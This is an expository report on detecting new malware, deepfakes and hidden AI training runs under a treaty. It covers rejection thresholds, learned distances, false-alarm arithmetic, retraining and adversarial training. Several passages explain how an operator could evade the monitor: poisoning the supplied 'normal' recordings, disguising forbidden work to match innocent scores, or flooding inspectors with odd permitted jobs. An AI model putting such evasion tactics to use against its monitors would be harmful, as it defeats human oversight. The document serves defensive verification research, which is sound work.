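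A company whose analysts can label 80 apps a day, the average capacity that Barbero and colleagues cite, can manage a queue of 26. But rejections rose every year as the malware changed. When the researchers required all ten parts to agree before accepting a verdict, Transcendent eventually rejected every app. Thresholds chosen to keep rejections low held the rejection rate below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps declined over time.

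### Measuring distance from known families

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, argue that the main difficulty is finding a good measure of distance. With thousands of features, most of them irrelevant, an arbitrary measure puts nearly everything far from everything else. CADE therefore learns its measure from labelled examples. A neural network reduces each file to a few numbers (seven in the Android test). For each pair of files, training adds a penalty of

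d² if the files belong to the same family, and (m − d)² if they belong to different families and d is less than m,

where d is the distance between the two files after the reduction and m is a chosen margin. This pulls each family into a tight group and pushes different families apart. A second penalty makes the network keep enough information to reconstruct the original features.

CADE then finds the centre of each family and measures how much its members' distances from the centre usually vary. Suppose the typical distance in one family is 1.0 and the usual variation is 0.2. A new file at a distance of 1.5 is 2.5 variations from typical, and one at 2.0 is 5 variations away. CADE flags a file if it is more than 3.5 variations from typical for every known family, so the limit is wider for a loosely grouped family than for a tight one.

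Yang and colleagues tested CADE on eight families of Android malware, leaving out each family in turn. Its average F1 for picking out the missing family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input without labels. On network traffic with three kinds of attack, CADE again scored 0.96, Transcend 0.65 and the autoencoder 0.74.

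The comparison may be unfair to Transcend. Barbero and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues chose Transcend's nonconformity score arbitrarily and left out its thresholds. Both groups agree that the choice of distance matters a great deal, and Barbero and colleagues suggest building better nonconformity scores from CADE's learned distance.

A harder test used 20,613 Windows malware files from a security company, covering 395 families. Yang and colleagues trained CADE on the largest families and tested it on files from the following month.

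| Families in training | F1 | New families found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

The F1 fell as the number of known families grew, partly because some new versions of known families lay further from their family's centre than the new families did. Flagging these versions as unfamiliar counted as a false alarm because they didn't come from a new family, although an analyst might well want to see them.

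More seriously for a verifier, the Android and Windows tests contained only malware. They show that CADE can separate new malware from old malware, but not that it can separate new malware from innocent software. The network test included innocent traffic, but new attacks seem to have made up between 28% and 71% of the test data. With that many attacks, CADE's average precision of 98% could still mean a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which would be far too high if attacks were rare.

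### Training only on genuine examples

A detector can also train only on genuine photographs and flag anything that doesn't resemble them, so "fake" becomes the default class instead of "real". In principle, it can then detect images from any future generator, as long as they differ measurably from photographs.

Davide Cozzolino and colleagues built a detector of this kind in *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024). A model trained on real photographs predicts each pixel from its surroundings, and the detector checks whether the actual pixels are more or less surprising than predicted. Across a wide range of generators, it was on average over 3% more accurate than the best earlier detectors. This is a good result for a detector trained on no fakes, but a modest gain over detectors that often fail on new generators.

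A detector that flags unfamiliar pictures can also flag genuine ones that are unusual. Compression, resizing and phone software all change the pixels, and no training set covers every combination. The open-source detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were trained on both real and fake material and still produced many false alarms. A detector trained only on genuine pictures depends even more on training data that covers their full range. Yang and colleagues make the same point about network monitors trained on normal traffic, which rely on the assumption that their training data covers every normal case.

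### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a verifier's sensors produce 1,000,000 innocent records a day and 10 records from a violation, and the detector flags half of the violation records. The table shows how the false-alarm rate affects the flags.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
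| 0.001% | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.0005% | 5 | 5 | 50% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about one flag in 2,000 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real flags, so nearly all of the possible improvement would come from reducing false alarms.

By the same calculation, Jordaney's result looks much less useful to a verifier. Transcend set aside 53% of the malware and 5.4% of the innocent apps, and 91% of its queue was malware because half of the test apps were malicious. At those rates, a million innocent records and 10 violation records would produce a queue of about 54,000 records, five of them violations.

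Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a similar case for a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 10 records each. Even if the detector catches all 20 records, its false-alarm rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson also cites research on power station and factory operators suggesting that most would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

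Grouping the records would help if false alarms were scattered at random. A concealed training run that lasts for weeks produces many records, and the detector would flag about half of them, but only 1% of the records from an ordinary job. But an innocent job that is unusual in one record will probably be unusual in most of its others, so it could look just like a violation.

### Unusual is not the same as forbidden

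Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why few network operators used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. Machine learning is good at finding activity similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find activity unlike them. It can detect only that something differs from the past. Whether the difference is an attack depends on what the network's rules forbid, which the training data doesn't contain. Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the distance between detecting a difference and determining whether it is an attack. They add that ordinary network traffic varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common, and an analyst has to spend time on each one.

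They did not reject machine learning for security, but advised researchers to target a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and find out why a detector works. Their objection is weaker where the rules allow only a few kinds of activity, because most departures from those would be worth investigating. By this standard, anomaly detection is poorly suited to a commercial data centre that rents computers to thousands of customers.

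Innocent activity also changes. Transcendent rejected a fairly stable share of innocent apps in the Android data, but Kaya and colleagues found that rejection also discarded a high share of innocent programs on real machines. Data centres would probably resemble those real machines, since operators regularly install new chips and take on new kinds of work. If a software update made 5% of innocent records look unfamiliar, the verifier in the example would get 50,000 extra flags a day.

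The verifier could add the new activity to the examples of normal work, but the operator could exploit this. Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually teach an anomaly detector to accept forbidden activity as normal. CADE assumes that nobody has tampered with its training examples, but in a treaty the operator supplies the recordings of permitted work from which the verifier learns what is normal.

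A careful evader can instead make forbidden activity look ordinary. If the disguised recordings have the same distribution of nonconformity scores as innocent ones, they also have the same distribution of p-values. A threshold that rejects 1% of innocent recordings then rejects 1% of disguised ones, which is no better than picking at random. Jordaney notes that malware authors often design malware to be indistinguishable from innocent software, so it can get high p-values for the wrong class.

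None of the tests of Transcendent or CADE measured performance against attackers trying to evade the system being tested. The malware authors in the Android data weren't doing so, and Yang and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on CADE to later research. The results therefore support using rejection against attacks that are new by accident or because their authors were avoiding a different detector. They give very little reason to expect rejection to catch a government that has studied the nonconformity score, unless making its activity look like permitted work is too expensive or physically impossible.

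### What an inspector can do with the verdict

An "unfamiliar" verdict is poor evidence of a violation, but it can justify asking questions. Barbero and colleagues suggest matching the response to the quality of the verdict. For example, when a website's detector labels an account fake, the owner has to prove their identity if the verdict passes the p-value test, but only has to solve a quick puzzle at the next login if it fails.

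An inspector could similarly ask the operator what a job was, request its logs, or have part of it run again under observation. These requests should be routine, with an agreed deadline and no suggestion of guilt. Otherwise each one could turn into a diplomatic dispute, and inspectors would soon stop making them. The treaty would also have to specify what happens when the operator gives no satisfactory answer, because otherwise the operator could ignore the requests.

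An inspector can ask more useful questions when they know what was strange about a recording. CADE looks for the smallest set of features that would have to change to bring a flagged file close to its nearest known family. For one file from FakeDoc, an Android malware family missing from training, it picked 42 of 1,340 features. Many involved reading or sending text messages, which fits other analysts' reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid messaging services.

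Jurečková and Jureček (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, learn one set of readable rules from a malware family's original files and another from its changed files, then count how often the two sets disagree. This method detected change with 92.08% accuracy across six families, and the differences between the rules show which features changed. But software had generated the changed files from known malware, so the test did not include new families. The method also needs a batch of files already known to belong to the family, which an inspector with a single strange recording wouldn't have.

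Suppose inspectors can follow up only 20 flags a day from the 10,005 in the example with a 1% false-alarm rate. If they choose at random, they will reach a record of a real violation about once every 100 days. If they start with the strangest recordings, as CADE's ranking allows, they would find a clumsy violation much sooner, but a well-disguised one would be near the bottom of the list. An operator could also fill the top of the list by running odd but permitted jobs. Inspectors should therefore probably split their time between the strangest recordings and recordings chosen at random, including ones the detector labelled innocent.

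## Catching up after a new method appears

Some time after an attacker starts using a new method, someone notices a strange file or recording and confirms that it was a real attack. Experts then collect and label examples, and engineers retrain the detector on them and send the new version to every place where the old one runs. Until the new version arrives, the old detector keeps missing the attack.

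Regular updates can make a large difference. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of use. Over the following years, a detector they never updated missed 38% of malware on average, while their best detector, which they retrained every month with 200 newly labelled apps, missed 9%.

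Experts can label only a small share of new apps. The security company Kaspersky counted 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025, according to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025). At 80 apps a day, the typical capacity mentioned earlier, a team would need about 28 years to label them all.

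### Choosing what experts should label

Active learning directs experts' limited labeling time to the files whose labels should help most. The detector scores all the new files, a selection rule picks some of them, and experts label only those. The most common rule picks the files with scores closest to the threshold, where the detector is least certain.

Chen, Ding and Wagner wanted a rule that would also pick out new malware families. Like CADE, their detector learns a measure of distance between files. CADE's training treats two malware families as just as different from each other as malware is from an innocent app. They found that this often placed new families among the innocent apps. Their training aims to put members of one family close together, keep any two malicious apps within a margin m of each other, and keep malicious and innocent apps at least 2m apart.

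To choose apps for labelling, the system treats its own verdict on each app as correct and measures how badly the app's distances from similar training examples break these rules. Suppose m is 1 and the detector classifies an app as innocent. The app lies 0.6 from its innocent neighbours, which adds no penalty because it is within the margin. But it lies 0.5 from some malicious apps, which should be at least 2 away, so it gets a penalty of 1.5. If there were no malware within a distance of 2, the penalty would be 0. The system then adds a term for the classifier's ordinary uncertainty and sends the apps with the highest totals to the experts.

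With 200 labels a month, the new method missed 9% of malware and flagged 0.48% of innocent apps, compared with 14% and 0.86% for the best earlier method. With only 50 labels a month, it did about as well as the best earlier method did with 400. Both methods did worse on apps from 2020 and 2021, where the new one missed 28% of malware and the earlier one missed 40%. The tests used later VirusTotal results instead of labels from analysts, so every label was available as soon as it was needed.

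This detector is called HCC in the earlier comparison of Android detectors. With 400 labels a month, it averaged an F1 of 93.5% in the original tests on APIGraph. Herzog and colleagues tested an adapted version with the same number of labels on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and it averaged 39.1%. Most of that gap probably comes from the difference in data, because other detectors they ran on APIGraph still reached about 93%.

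Even with monthly retraining, each of the ten detectors tested on the newer apps lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month, or roughly 24 to 48 points over the 30 months. The five methods tested on three older datasets showed little or no decline, so how well retraining works depends heavily on which years and labels researchers use.

One weakness was in the choice of apps to label. The 400 apps that a detector classified with the least confidence contained only 17% to 31% of its mistakes that month, while a random 400 would have contained about 12%. More than two-thirds of the mistakes would therefore never have reached an expert, including any attack that the detector confidently classified as harmless. CADE's distance score did especially badly. Among the 1% of apps that it ranked as most typical of a known group, the error rate was 16.8%, about twice the average.

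*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight rules for choosing which files to label. The Windows test started with a classifier trained on one month of files. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier caught 56.6% of malware if it was never retrained and 86.7% if it was updated monthly with every new file labelled. The table shows detection rates when experts labelled only part of each month's files.

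| Files chosen for labelling | 1% labelled | 2% labelled | 5% labelled | 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Least certain | 59.4% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 85.5% |
| Uncertain and unlike one another | 69.0% | 73.5% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Farthest from files already chosen | 55.7% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 73.2% |

With 10% of the labels, the best rule for choosing files came within about a percentage point of labelling everything. With 1% or 2%, choosing the files the classifier was least certain about was clearly worse than choosing at random, and choosing the most distant files was slightly worse than not retraining at all. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small selection can be unrepresentative or full of unusual files that distort the classifier. On Android apps, choosing by uncertainty beat random choice in most comparisons, even with few labels.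 The Windows classifier started from only one month of data, so its uncertainty may have been a poor guide at first.

This is another reason for inspectors to pick some recordings at random, especially when they can check very few. But even 1% was a lot of labels, because the Windows collection held 1.5 million files.

One way to reduce expert labelling is to let the detector label new files itself and train on the labels it is most confident about. In the Windows test, this reduced detection to between 47% and 52%, compared with 56.6% for a classifier that was never updated. If a detector confidently labels a new attack as harmless, training on that label reinforces the error. Self-labelling helped when experts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the files and the detector added a fairly small number of its own labels.

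Better features can reduce the need for labels. When Saul and colleagues retrained their decision trees every month with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, detection rose to 95.8%, but Trident did slightly better with no new labels.

### Retraining when the data change

A defender also has to decide how often to retrain. Zola, Bruse and Galar (2023) found in *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* that malware classifiers can perform poorly after only a few months. They suggest retraining about that often, on fewer but more recent files. A fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed and can be too slow after a large change.

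Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues tested retraining malware classifiers only when the data had measurably changed (*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, August 2026). They sorted the files of an Android malware family by date into batches of 50. Their most successful method draws a boundary around the bulk of one batch, then counts how many files in the next batch fall outside it. Suppose 5 files in the first batch are outside and 45 inside, so the ratio of outside to inside is 0.11. If the next batch has 15 outside and 35 inside, the ratio rises by 0.32 to 0.43, and a system with a threshold of 0.2 for the change would retrain. This check needs no labels, but the retraining does.

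A neural network that was never retrained was right 82.5% of the time. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 96.7%. Retraining it only when drift was detected gave 94.9%, with about 65% fewer retrainings.

The experiment somewhat overstates how well all of these methods work. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each network's settings on the same files they tested it on, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They also trained each new network on labelled files from the first batch it then had to classify, as if labels were available immediately. The test included no harmless apps, so the networks only had to tell known malware families apart.

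A drift alarm responds to changes in a whole batch, which is a more serious problem for a verifier. In the earlier example, a hidden training run adds 10 records a day to a million innocent ones. Even if all 10 fall outside the boundary, the ratio changes by about 0.00001, and an alarm sensitive enough to detect that would go off constantly. A verifier can use measured drift to learn that new chips or new kinds of work have made the detector out of date, but would almost certainly miss a single violation this way.

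### How long discovery takes

Every study so far assumes that experts see and recognise the new attack. In practice this can take most of a year. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long attackers had used software flaws before the flaws became public. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for the first appearance of each file.

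The study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. These zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, with a median of 8 months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. The count leaves out flaws that were still secret when the study ended, so the true average may well have been longer.

The best current figures measure the time from a break-in until somebody discovers it, which is slightly different from the time it takes to catch up with a new method. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

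Bilge and Dumitras timed an attack method from its first recorded use anywhere until the flaw became public, while Mandiant timed individual break-ins, so these figures don't show that discovery has become twenty times faster since 2012. Criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom carried out many of the break-ins Mandiant timed. A government hiding a violation would behave more like a spy, so 122 days is a better guide than 14. Even 122 may be too low, because it includes only intrusions that were eventually found.

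Software makers also have little time to get ahead of attackers. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the maker releases a patch.

Labelling a file can also be slow, even after someone has a copy of it. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of how criminals distribute malware, reports that VirusTotal sometimes takes months or years to flag a malicious file. EMBER2024 waited at least 30 days before using VirusTotal's verdicts.

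### Adding up the exposure

The period during which a new method works is the sum of the steps:

exposure = discovery + labelling + retraining and testing + deployment.

The discovery times in the table below come from Mandiant and from Bilge and Dumitras. The other times are invented and are the same in every column.

| Days spent on | Typical break-in, 2025 | Espionage, 2025 | Zero-day attack, 2008–2011 |
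|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 14 | 122 | 312 |
| Labelling | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Retraining and testing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Deployment | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total exposure | 65 | 173 | 363 |

Halving the labelling time saves 15 days in each case. That is 23% of the exposure for a typical break-in and 4% for the older zero-day attacks, where discovery takes 86% of the total. Active learning and quick retraining therefore do very little to shorten exposure to an attack that stays hidden for most of a year.

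Some days of exposure do more harm than others, though. Bilge and Dumitras found that after a flaw became public, the number of attacks using it rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, as other criminals copied the method. Suppose the espionage case involves one attack a day for the 122 days before discovery and 100 a day for the 51 days after it. That makes 122 attacks before discovery and 5,100 after. In this example, an antivirus company can prevent most of the harm by labelling and deploying faster, even though most of the days of exposure come before discovery.

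A treaty verifier is usually in the opposite position, because a single large violation may be all the operator needs and can do harm even if nobody copies it. If a hidden training run takes 100 days and discovery takes 122, the run ends 22 days before anybody notices. Faster retraining of the detector would help only against the next hidden run, and it might not help much even then, because deployment could require the other parties' consent to change the detector. If deployment took a year instead of 14 days, the total exposure in the espionage column would be 524 days.

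### Testing stored evidence again

A verifier can also keep evidence and test it later with better methods. This can reveal a violation that today's detector misses, but it doesn't shorten the exposure.

Anti-doping laboratories freeze athletes' urine samples after the Olympic Games so that they can be retested later. In 2016, the International Olympic Committee announced that retests of 1,243 samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games had found 98 athletes with banned substances that the original tests missed. Laboratories had since learned to detect steroid breakdown products that stay in the body much longer than the ones they used to look for. The committee chose samples partly by who had won medals or might compete again that summer, so the 8% rate doesn't measure how common doping was.

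Anti-doping rules had allowed new cases for up to eight years after an offence, and the stored Beijing samples had nearly reached that age. The limit is now ten years. Retesting of the London samples continued until 2022 and by then had uncovered 73 violations and led to athletes losing 31 medals.

Bilge and Dumitras did much the same with computer records. Once the flaws were public, they searched stored data on old downloads and found who had used the flaws earlier. For 11 of the 18 flaws, nobody had previously known that attacks took place before disclosure. The search worked because the records went back about four years. Kutscher warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover a 400-day intrusion, the first 310 days of evidence are gone.

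A data centre's sensor recordings would be harder to retest with newer methods than an athlete's urine. A frozen urine sample still contains substances that nobody thought to look for when it was collected, but a recording contains only what the sensor measured. If a power sensor stores one average a minute, no later method can recover a pattern that lasted a second. The verifier should therefore keep raw readings, in as much detail as is practical, as well as the detector's scores.

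Operators would object that raw readings might reveal their customers' work. One solution is to encrypt the recordings with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither can read them alone. The verifier could also keep a digital fingerprint of each recording, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data. But an operator with something to hide could refuse to use its key, or claim to have lost it, so the treaty would have to treat either as a violation in itself.

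Retesting everything would also produce many false alarms. A verifier that stores a million records a day for eight years has about 2.9 billion records, so a new detector with a false-alarm rate of only 0.001% would flag about 29,000 innocent ones. Inspectors would do better to follow the Olympic committee and choose which periods and sites to retest, such as the months before a country released a surprisingly capable model.

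### Learning from very few violations

An inspectorate may confirm only one or two violations in a decade, while the malware detectors above got hundreds of labelled files every month. The inspectorate's labels would also be less reliable than an antivirus analyst's, because an inspector who asks what a job was depends partly on the answer of an operator who has a reason to hide violations.

One confirmed violation could yield thousands of sensor records, but they would all come from one site, one type of chip and one disguise. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise the building rather than the violation. Inspectors who understood the disguise could reproduce it on other machines to get more varied examples, which would probably be more useful than the original records.

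Retesting stored evidence can deter violations that early detection alone would not. Suppose a violation is worth 10 units to a government and the penalty is 20. Inspectors have a 20% chance of catching it early, in which case the government gains nothing and incurs the penalty. Without stored evidence, the expected result of cheating is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = +4, so the government can expect to gain by cheating. If later retesting exposes half of the violations that inspectors missed, with the same penalty, the expected result becomes 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (10 − 0.5 × 20) = −4, so the government can expect to lose.

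That reversal depends on the late penalty being about as heavy as the early one. If the violation has made the government so strong that other countries can impose a penalty of only 5, the expected gain from cheating is positive again, at 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (10 − 0.5 × 5) = +2. The Olympic committee could at least take back a medal eight years later. A treaty could likewise require a government to delete a model it had trained illegally, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that no copy survived, and the government would already have had years to use it.

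## Training on attacks invented by the defender

Every way of catching up with a new attack needs at least one real example of it. A defender who can't wait for one can invent attacks, train the detector on them, and hope that the next real attack resembles one of the invented ones. A treaty verifier could do this before the treaty is signed, while it is still free to change the detector.

### Fake faces made from a single photograph

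A face swap pastes one person's face into a picture of somebody else. Researchers used to imitate this by blending photographs of two people. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, made each fake from one photograph. They expected face-swapping tools to improve until the pasted face almost matched its surroundings, so they wanted training fakes with very faint signs of blending.

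Their software copies a photograph and slightly changes the color or sharpness of one copy. It also resizes and shifts one of the copies, called the source, so that the two faces no longer line up exactly. It then finds the face, draws a mask over it, and distorts and blurs the mask's edge. Finally it blends the copies pixel by pixel:

blended pixel = M × source pixel + (1 − M) × target pixel.

The mask's value, M, is 0 outside the face and at most 1 inside it. If a pixel's brightness is 120 in the source and 100 in the target, the result is 115 where M is 0.75 and 105 near the edge, where M is 0.25. The picture still looks like an ordinary photograph of the same person, but it has a faint border and small mismatches in color, sharpness and position.

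The detector trains on these pictures as fakes and on the unblended target copies as real. Each pair shows the same person in front of the same background, so the two pictures differ only in the traces of blending. The photographs came from 720 genuine videos in FaceForensics++. Shiohara and Yamasaki used no actual deepfakes to train the detector or to choose which version to keep. The table gives the detector's AUC on five other datasets, next to the best earlier result in their comparison.

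| Test dataset | Self-blended images | Best earlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.932 | 0.900 |
| DFD | 0.976 | 0.991 |
| DFDC | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| DFDC preview | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| FFIW | 0.848 | 0.745 |

This is impressive for a detector that had never trained on a deepfake, and much of the result is due to better training pictures. When Shiohara and Yamasaki trained the same type of network on different pictures, the average AUC over three datasets was 0.67 with an earlier kind of two-person blend and 0.79 with self-blended images. But adding another kind of two-person blend to the training set lowered the AUC on four of the five datasets.

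The deepfakes in these tests were new to the detector, but most still involved pasting or altering a face in a real picture. On faces that a generator made from scratch, the detector's AUC was only 0.69.

### Steering a generator towards the detector's mistakes

Shiohara and Yamasaki chose in advance which traces to imitate. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) developed PROBE for wholly synthetic images. This method, described in *Where Detectors Fail*, searches for pictures that the detector gets wrong.

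It starts with a trained detector and a generator whose images the detector already knows, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Cao and colleagues leave the generator's own weights fixed and add a small set of adjustable ones. The generator draws a picture from a text prompt, and the detector estimates the probability p that the picture is fake. Training then changes the added weights to reduce

−log(1 − p) + λ × (difference from the unmodified generator's picture for the same prompt).

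The logarithm makes the penalty large when the detector recognises the fake. It is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and 0.2 when p is 0.2. A separate image-recognition network measures the difference. Without this term, the generator could fool the detector with a garbled image instead of a realistic one. The researchers save 20,000 pictures from this process, add an equal number of real photographs, and retrain the detector on these and its original training data.

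On seven benchmarks, a detector based on ResNet-50 improved from 63.5% to 78.1% in balanced accuracy, and a stronger one based on the vision model DINOv2 improved from 87.4% to 93.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real images and the share of fakes that a detector classifies correctly.

Some of that gain comes from having more training data. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures from the same prompts raised the ResNet-50 detector's score from 62.9% to 67.5%, while the steered pictures raised it to 76.0%, so roughly a third of the improvement came without steering. Repeated rounds of attack and defence, which researchers have also tried on AI hardware monitoring, added only 1.3 points in the second round and 0.7 in the third. Using three generators instead of one, with the same total number of pictures, added 2.1 points.

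The averages hide complete failures on some generators. The next table shows the ResNet-50 detector's balanced accuracy on one of the benchmarks, Synthbuster.

| Generator | Before PROBE | After PROBE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Midjourney | 65.2% | 93.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 59.7% | 93.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 54.5% | 90.2% |
| GLIDE | 52.0% | 57.4% |
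| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| Firefly | 49.0% | 46.9% |

Synthbuster pairs every generator with the same real photographs. The retrained detector scored 94.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it must have accepted at least 89.8% of those photographs as real. Its 46.9% on Firefly therefore means it caught at most 4% of Firefly's images. PROBE made the detector excellent on three unfamiliar generators but left it practically useless on two others, and a defender could not have predicted from the training process which generators it would fail on.

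PROBE also failed on BigGAN, where the detector's balanced accuracy was 50.0% before PROBE and 49.4% after. Cao and colleagues found that BigGAN's images lie far from the steered pictures in the detector's internal features and have a grid-like frequency pattern that the steered pictures lack. In *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that different generators leave traces in largely separate frequency bands, which would help explain why training on steered pictures from a diffusion model doesn't prepare a detector for a GAN. But they also found strong separation between two GANs, so separate bands can't fully explain which generators PROBE helps with.

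The DINOv2 detector improved from 80.2% to 95.0% on BigGAN. It was weakest on FLUX, where it improved from 49.3% to only 66.8%.

The test was also not strict enough. Cao and colleagues checked accuracy on all the benchmarks after each pass through the training data and used the results to decide when to stop, so the "unseen" generators influenced which version of the detector they kept. Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiment with FOX showed how much that kind of choice can matter. A verifier preparing for an unknown disguise couldn't use results on that disguise to decide when to stop training, and should expect a smaller gain.

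### Many generators or many kinds of generator

A defender can collect thousands of generators instead of exploring variations on one. In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) gathered 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. They downloaded 4,763 of the generators from a website where people share models. Nearly all of the downloaded generators work on compressed images, as Stable Diffusion does, and many are hobbyists' adaptations of Stable Diffusion. The collection shows what a defender could gain by making many such variants, although Park and Owens collected theirs rather than inventing them.

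The best detector trained on this collection was right 89.2% of the time on 21 generators kept out of training, 11 of them commercial. An existing detector trained on eight generators scored 81.8%, and one trained only on ProGAN scored 51.3%. However, training on many generators doesn't guarantee high accuracy. When Park and Owens used their own training procedure on an older collection of 140 generators, accuracy was only 56.2%. That collection had just 140,000 images, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

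To separate variety from quantity, they held the training set at 100,000 fake images and drew them from between 3 and 3,333 of the downloaded generators. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then levelled off. It improved even on images from GANs, which the training set didn't include. Training on 1,000 random generators also worked better than training on 10 popular ones at every training-set size, and the advantage was larger for accuracy than for a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Variety therefore seems to make a fixed threshold more reliable, which helps a verifier who can't adjust it later.

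Adding different kinds of generator to the training set helped far more than adding variants of one kind. A detector trained on 19 hand-picked generators of several types did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on all 4,763 downloaded generators, and it used fewer than half as many images. Training on both sets worked better still. If the same is true of disguises for AI training, a verifier's engineers should develop a few distinct disguises before they produce hundreds of variations on one.

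Park and Owens also got consistently better results by retraining the whole vision model than by leaving it fixed. But long retraining hurt FOX, probably because nearly all of its training fakes came from one generator and gave the model only a narrow set of traces to fit. Heavy retraining may be safe for a verifier only if its invented attacks are varied.

Even so, Park and Owens consider the error rates too high for many critical uses and advise against directly using detectors trained on their dataset in the real world.

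### Altered malware

Defenders against malware do something similar called adversarial training. Software alters a malicious program, in ways meant to preserve what the program does, until a classifier accepts it. The defender labels the altered program as malicious and trains on it. In the version that Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, describe, training minimises the sum over all programs of

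λ × (largest loss over the permitted alterations) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the unaltered program).

With λ at 0.5, a malicious program with a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 2.3 after the worst permitted alteration contributes 1.2 to the sum. Almost all of that comes from the alteration, so training concentrates on it. The defender decides which alterations are permitted, and any that the defender hasn't listed add nothing to the sum.

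Lucas and colleagues tested three kinds of attack by an opponent with complete knowledge of the classifier. Training the classifier on weaker versions of each attack, which took less computation to generate, usually helped. In the best cases, the success rates of the three attacks fell from 90% to 5%, from 26% to 6% and from 84% to 30%. Training could also reduce the success of attacks it had not included, by up to 65%. A classifier trained on all three kinds of attack came close to the best result against each. Training on random alterations gave no protection against these attacks, which fits with PROBE's advantage over ordinary extra pictures. Searching for the detector's mistakes takes a lot of computation, though. One pass through the training data took between one and ten days, with more than 140 programs generating altered malware in parallel on 13 servers.

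An earlier study, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), also found that only adversarial training helped substantially among the defences it tested. However, it warned that adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training and may not stop unknown ones.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, provide a much larger set of altered programs, with 44,347 sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type. Classifiers that had not trained on any of them missed 26.1% of the altered programs in the family test and 72.9% in the type test. Adding correctly labelled examples to the training data lowered both miss rates.

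Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When altered programs labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the share missed in the family test rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem. An operator could exploit this by including a few disguised training runs in the recordings of permitted work it gives the verifier.

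Košťál and Jureček used the same tools to make the training and test examples, so the benefit from correct labels is weaker evidence about new attacks. They also didn't check that the altered programs still worked. Alterations tuned to fool one classifier seldom fooled leading antivirus products, which suggests that attacks invented against one malware detector mostly exploit weaknesses specific to that detector. In the PROBE experiments, by contrast, pictures steered against three detectors largely overlapped.

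### When the real attack is unlike the invented ones

In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained detectors on normal images and on artificial anomalies made by altering those images, then tested the detectors on 420 tasks. In one comparison, the anomalies to be detected were flipped images. A detector trained on flipped images had an AUC of 0.98, while one trained on images with a patch blanked out had an AUC of 0.67.

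Training on poorly chosen invented attacks can also make a detector worse than training on none. In one test, pictures of airplanes counted as normal and pictures of anything else as anomalies. Training on rotated airplanes as invented anomalies improved average detection, with large gains on birds, frogs and deer. But the detector became worse at flagging cars and trucks, which a detector trained without invented anomalies had flagged easily. A verifier who looked only at the average would miss this decline.

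As a precaution, a defender could keep the plain detector alongside the one trained on invented attacks and flag anything that either detector flags. This would preserve the easy detections but combine the false alarms of both.

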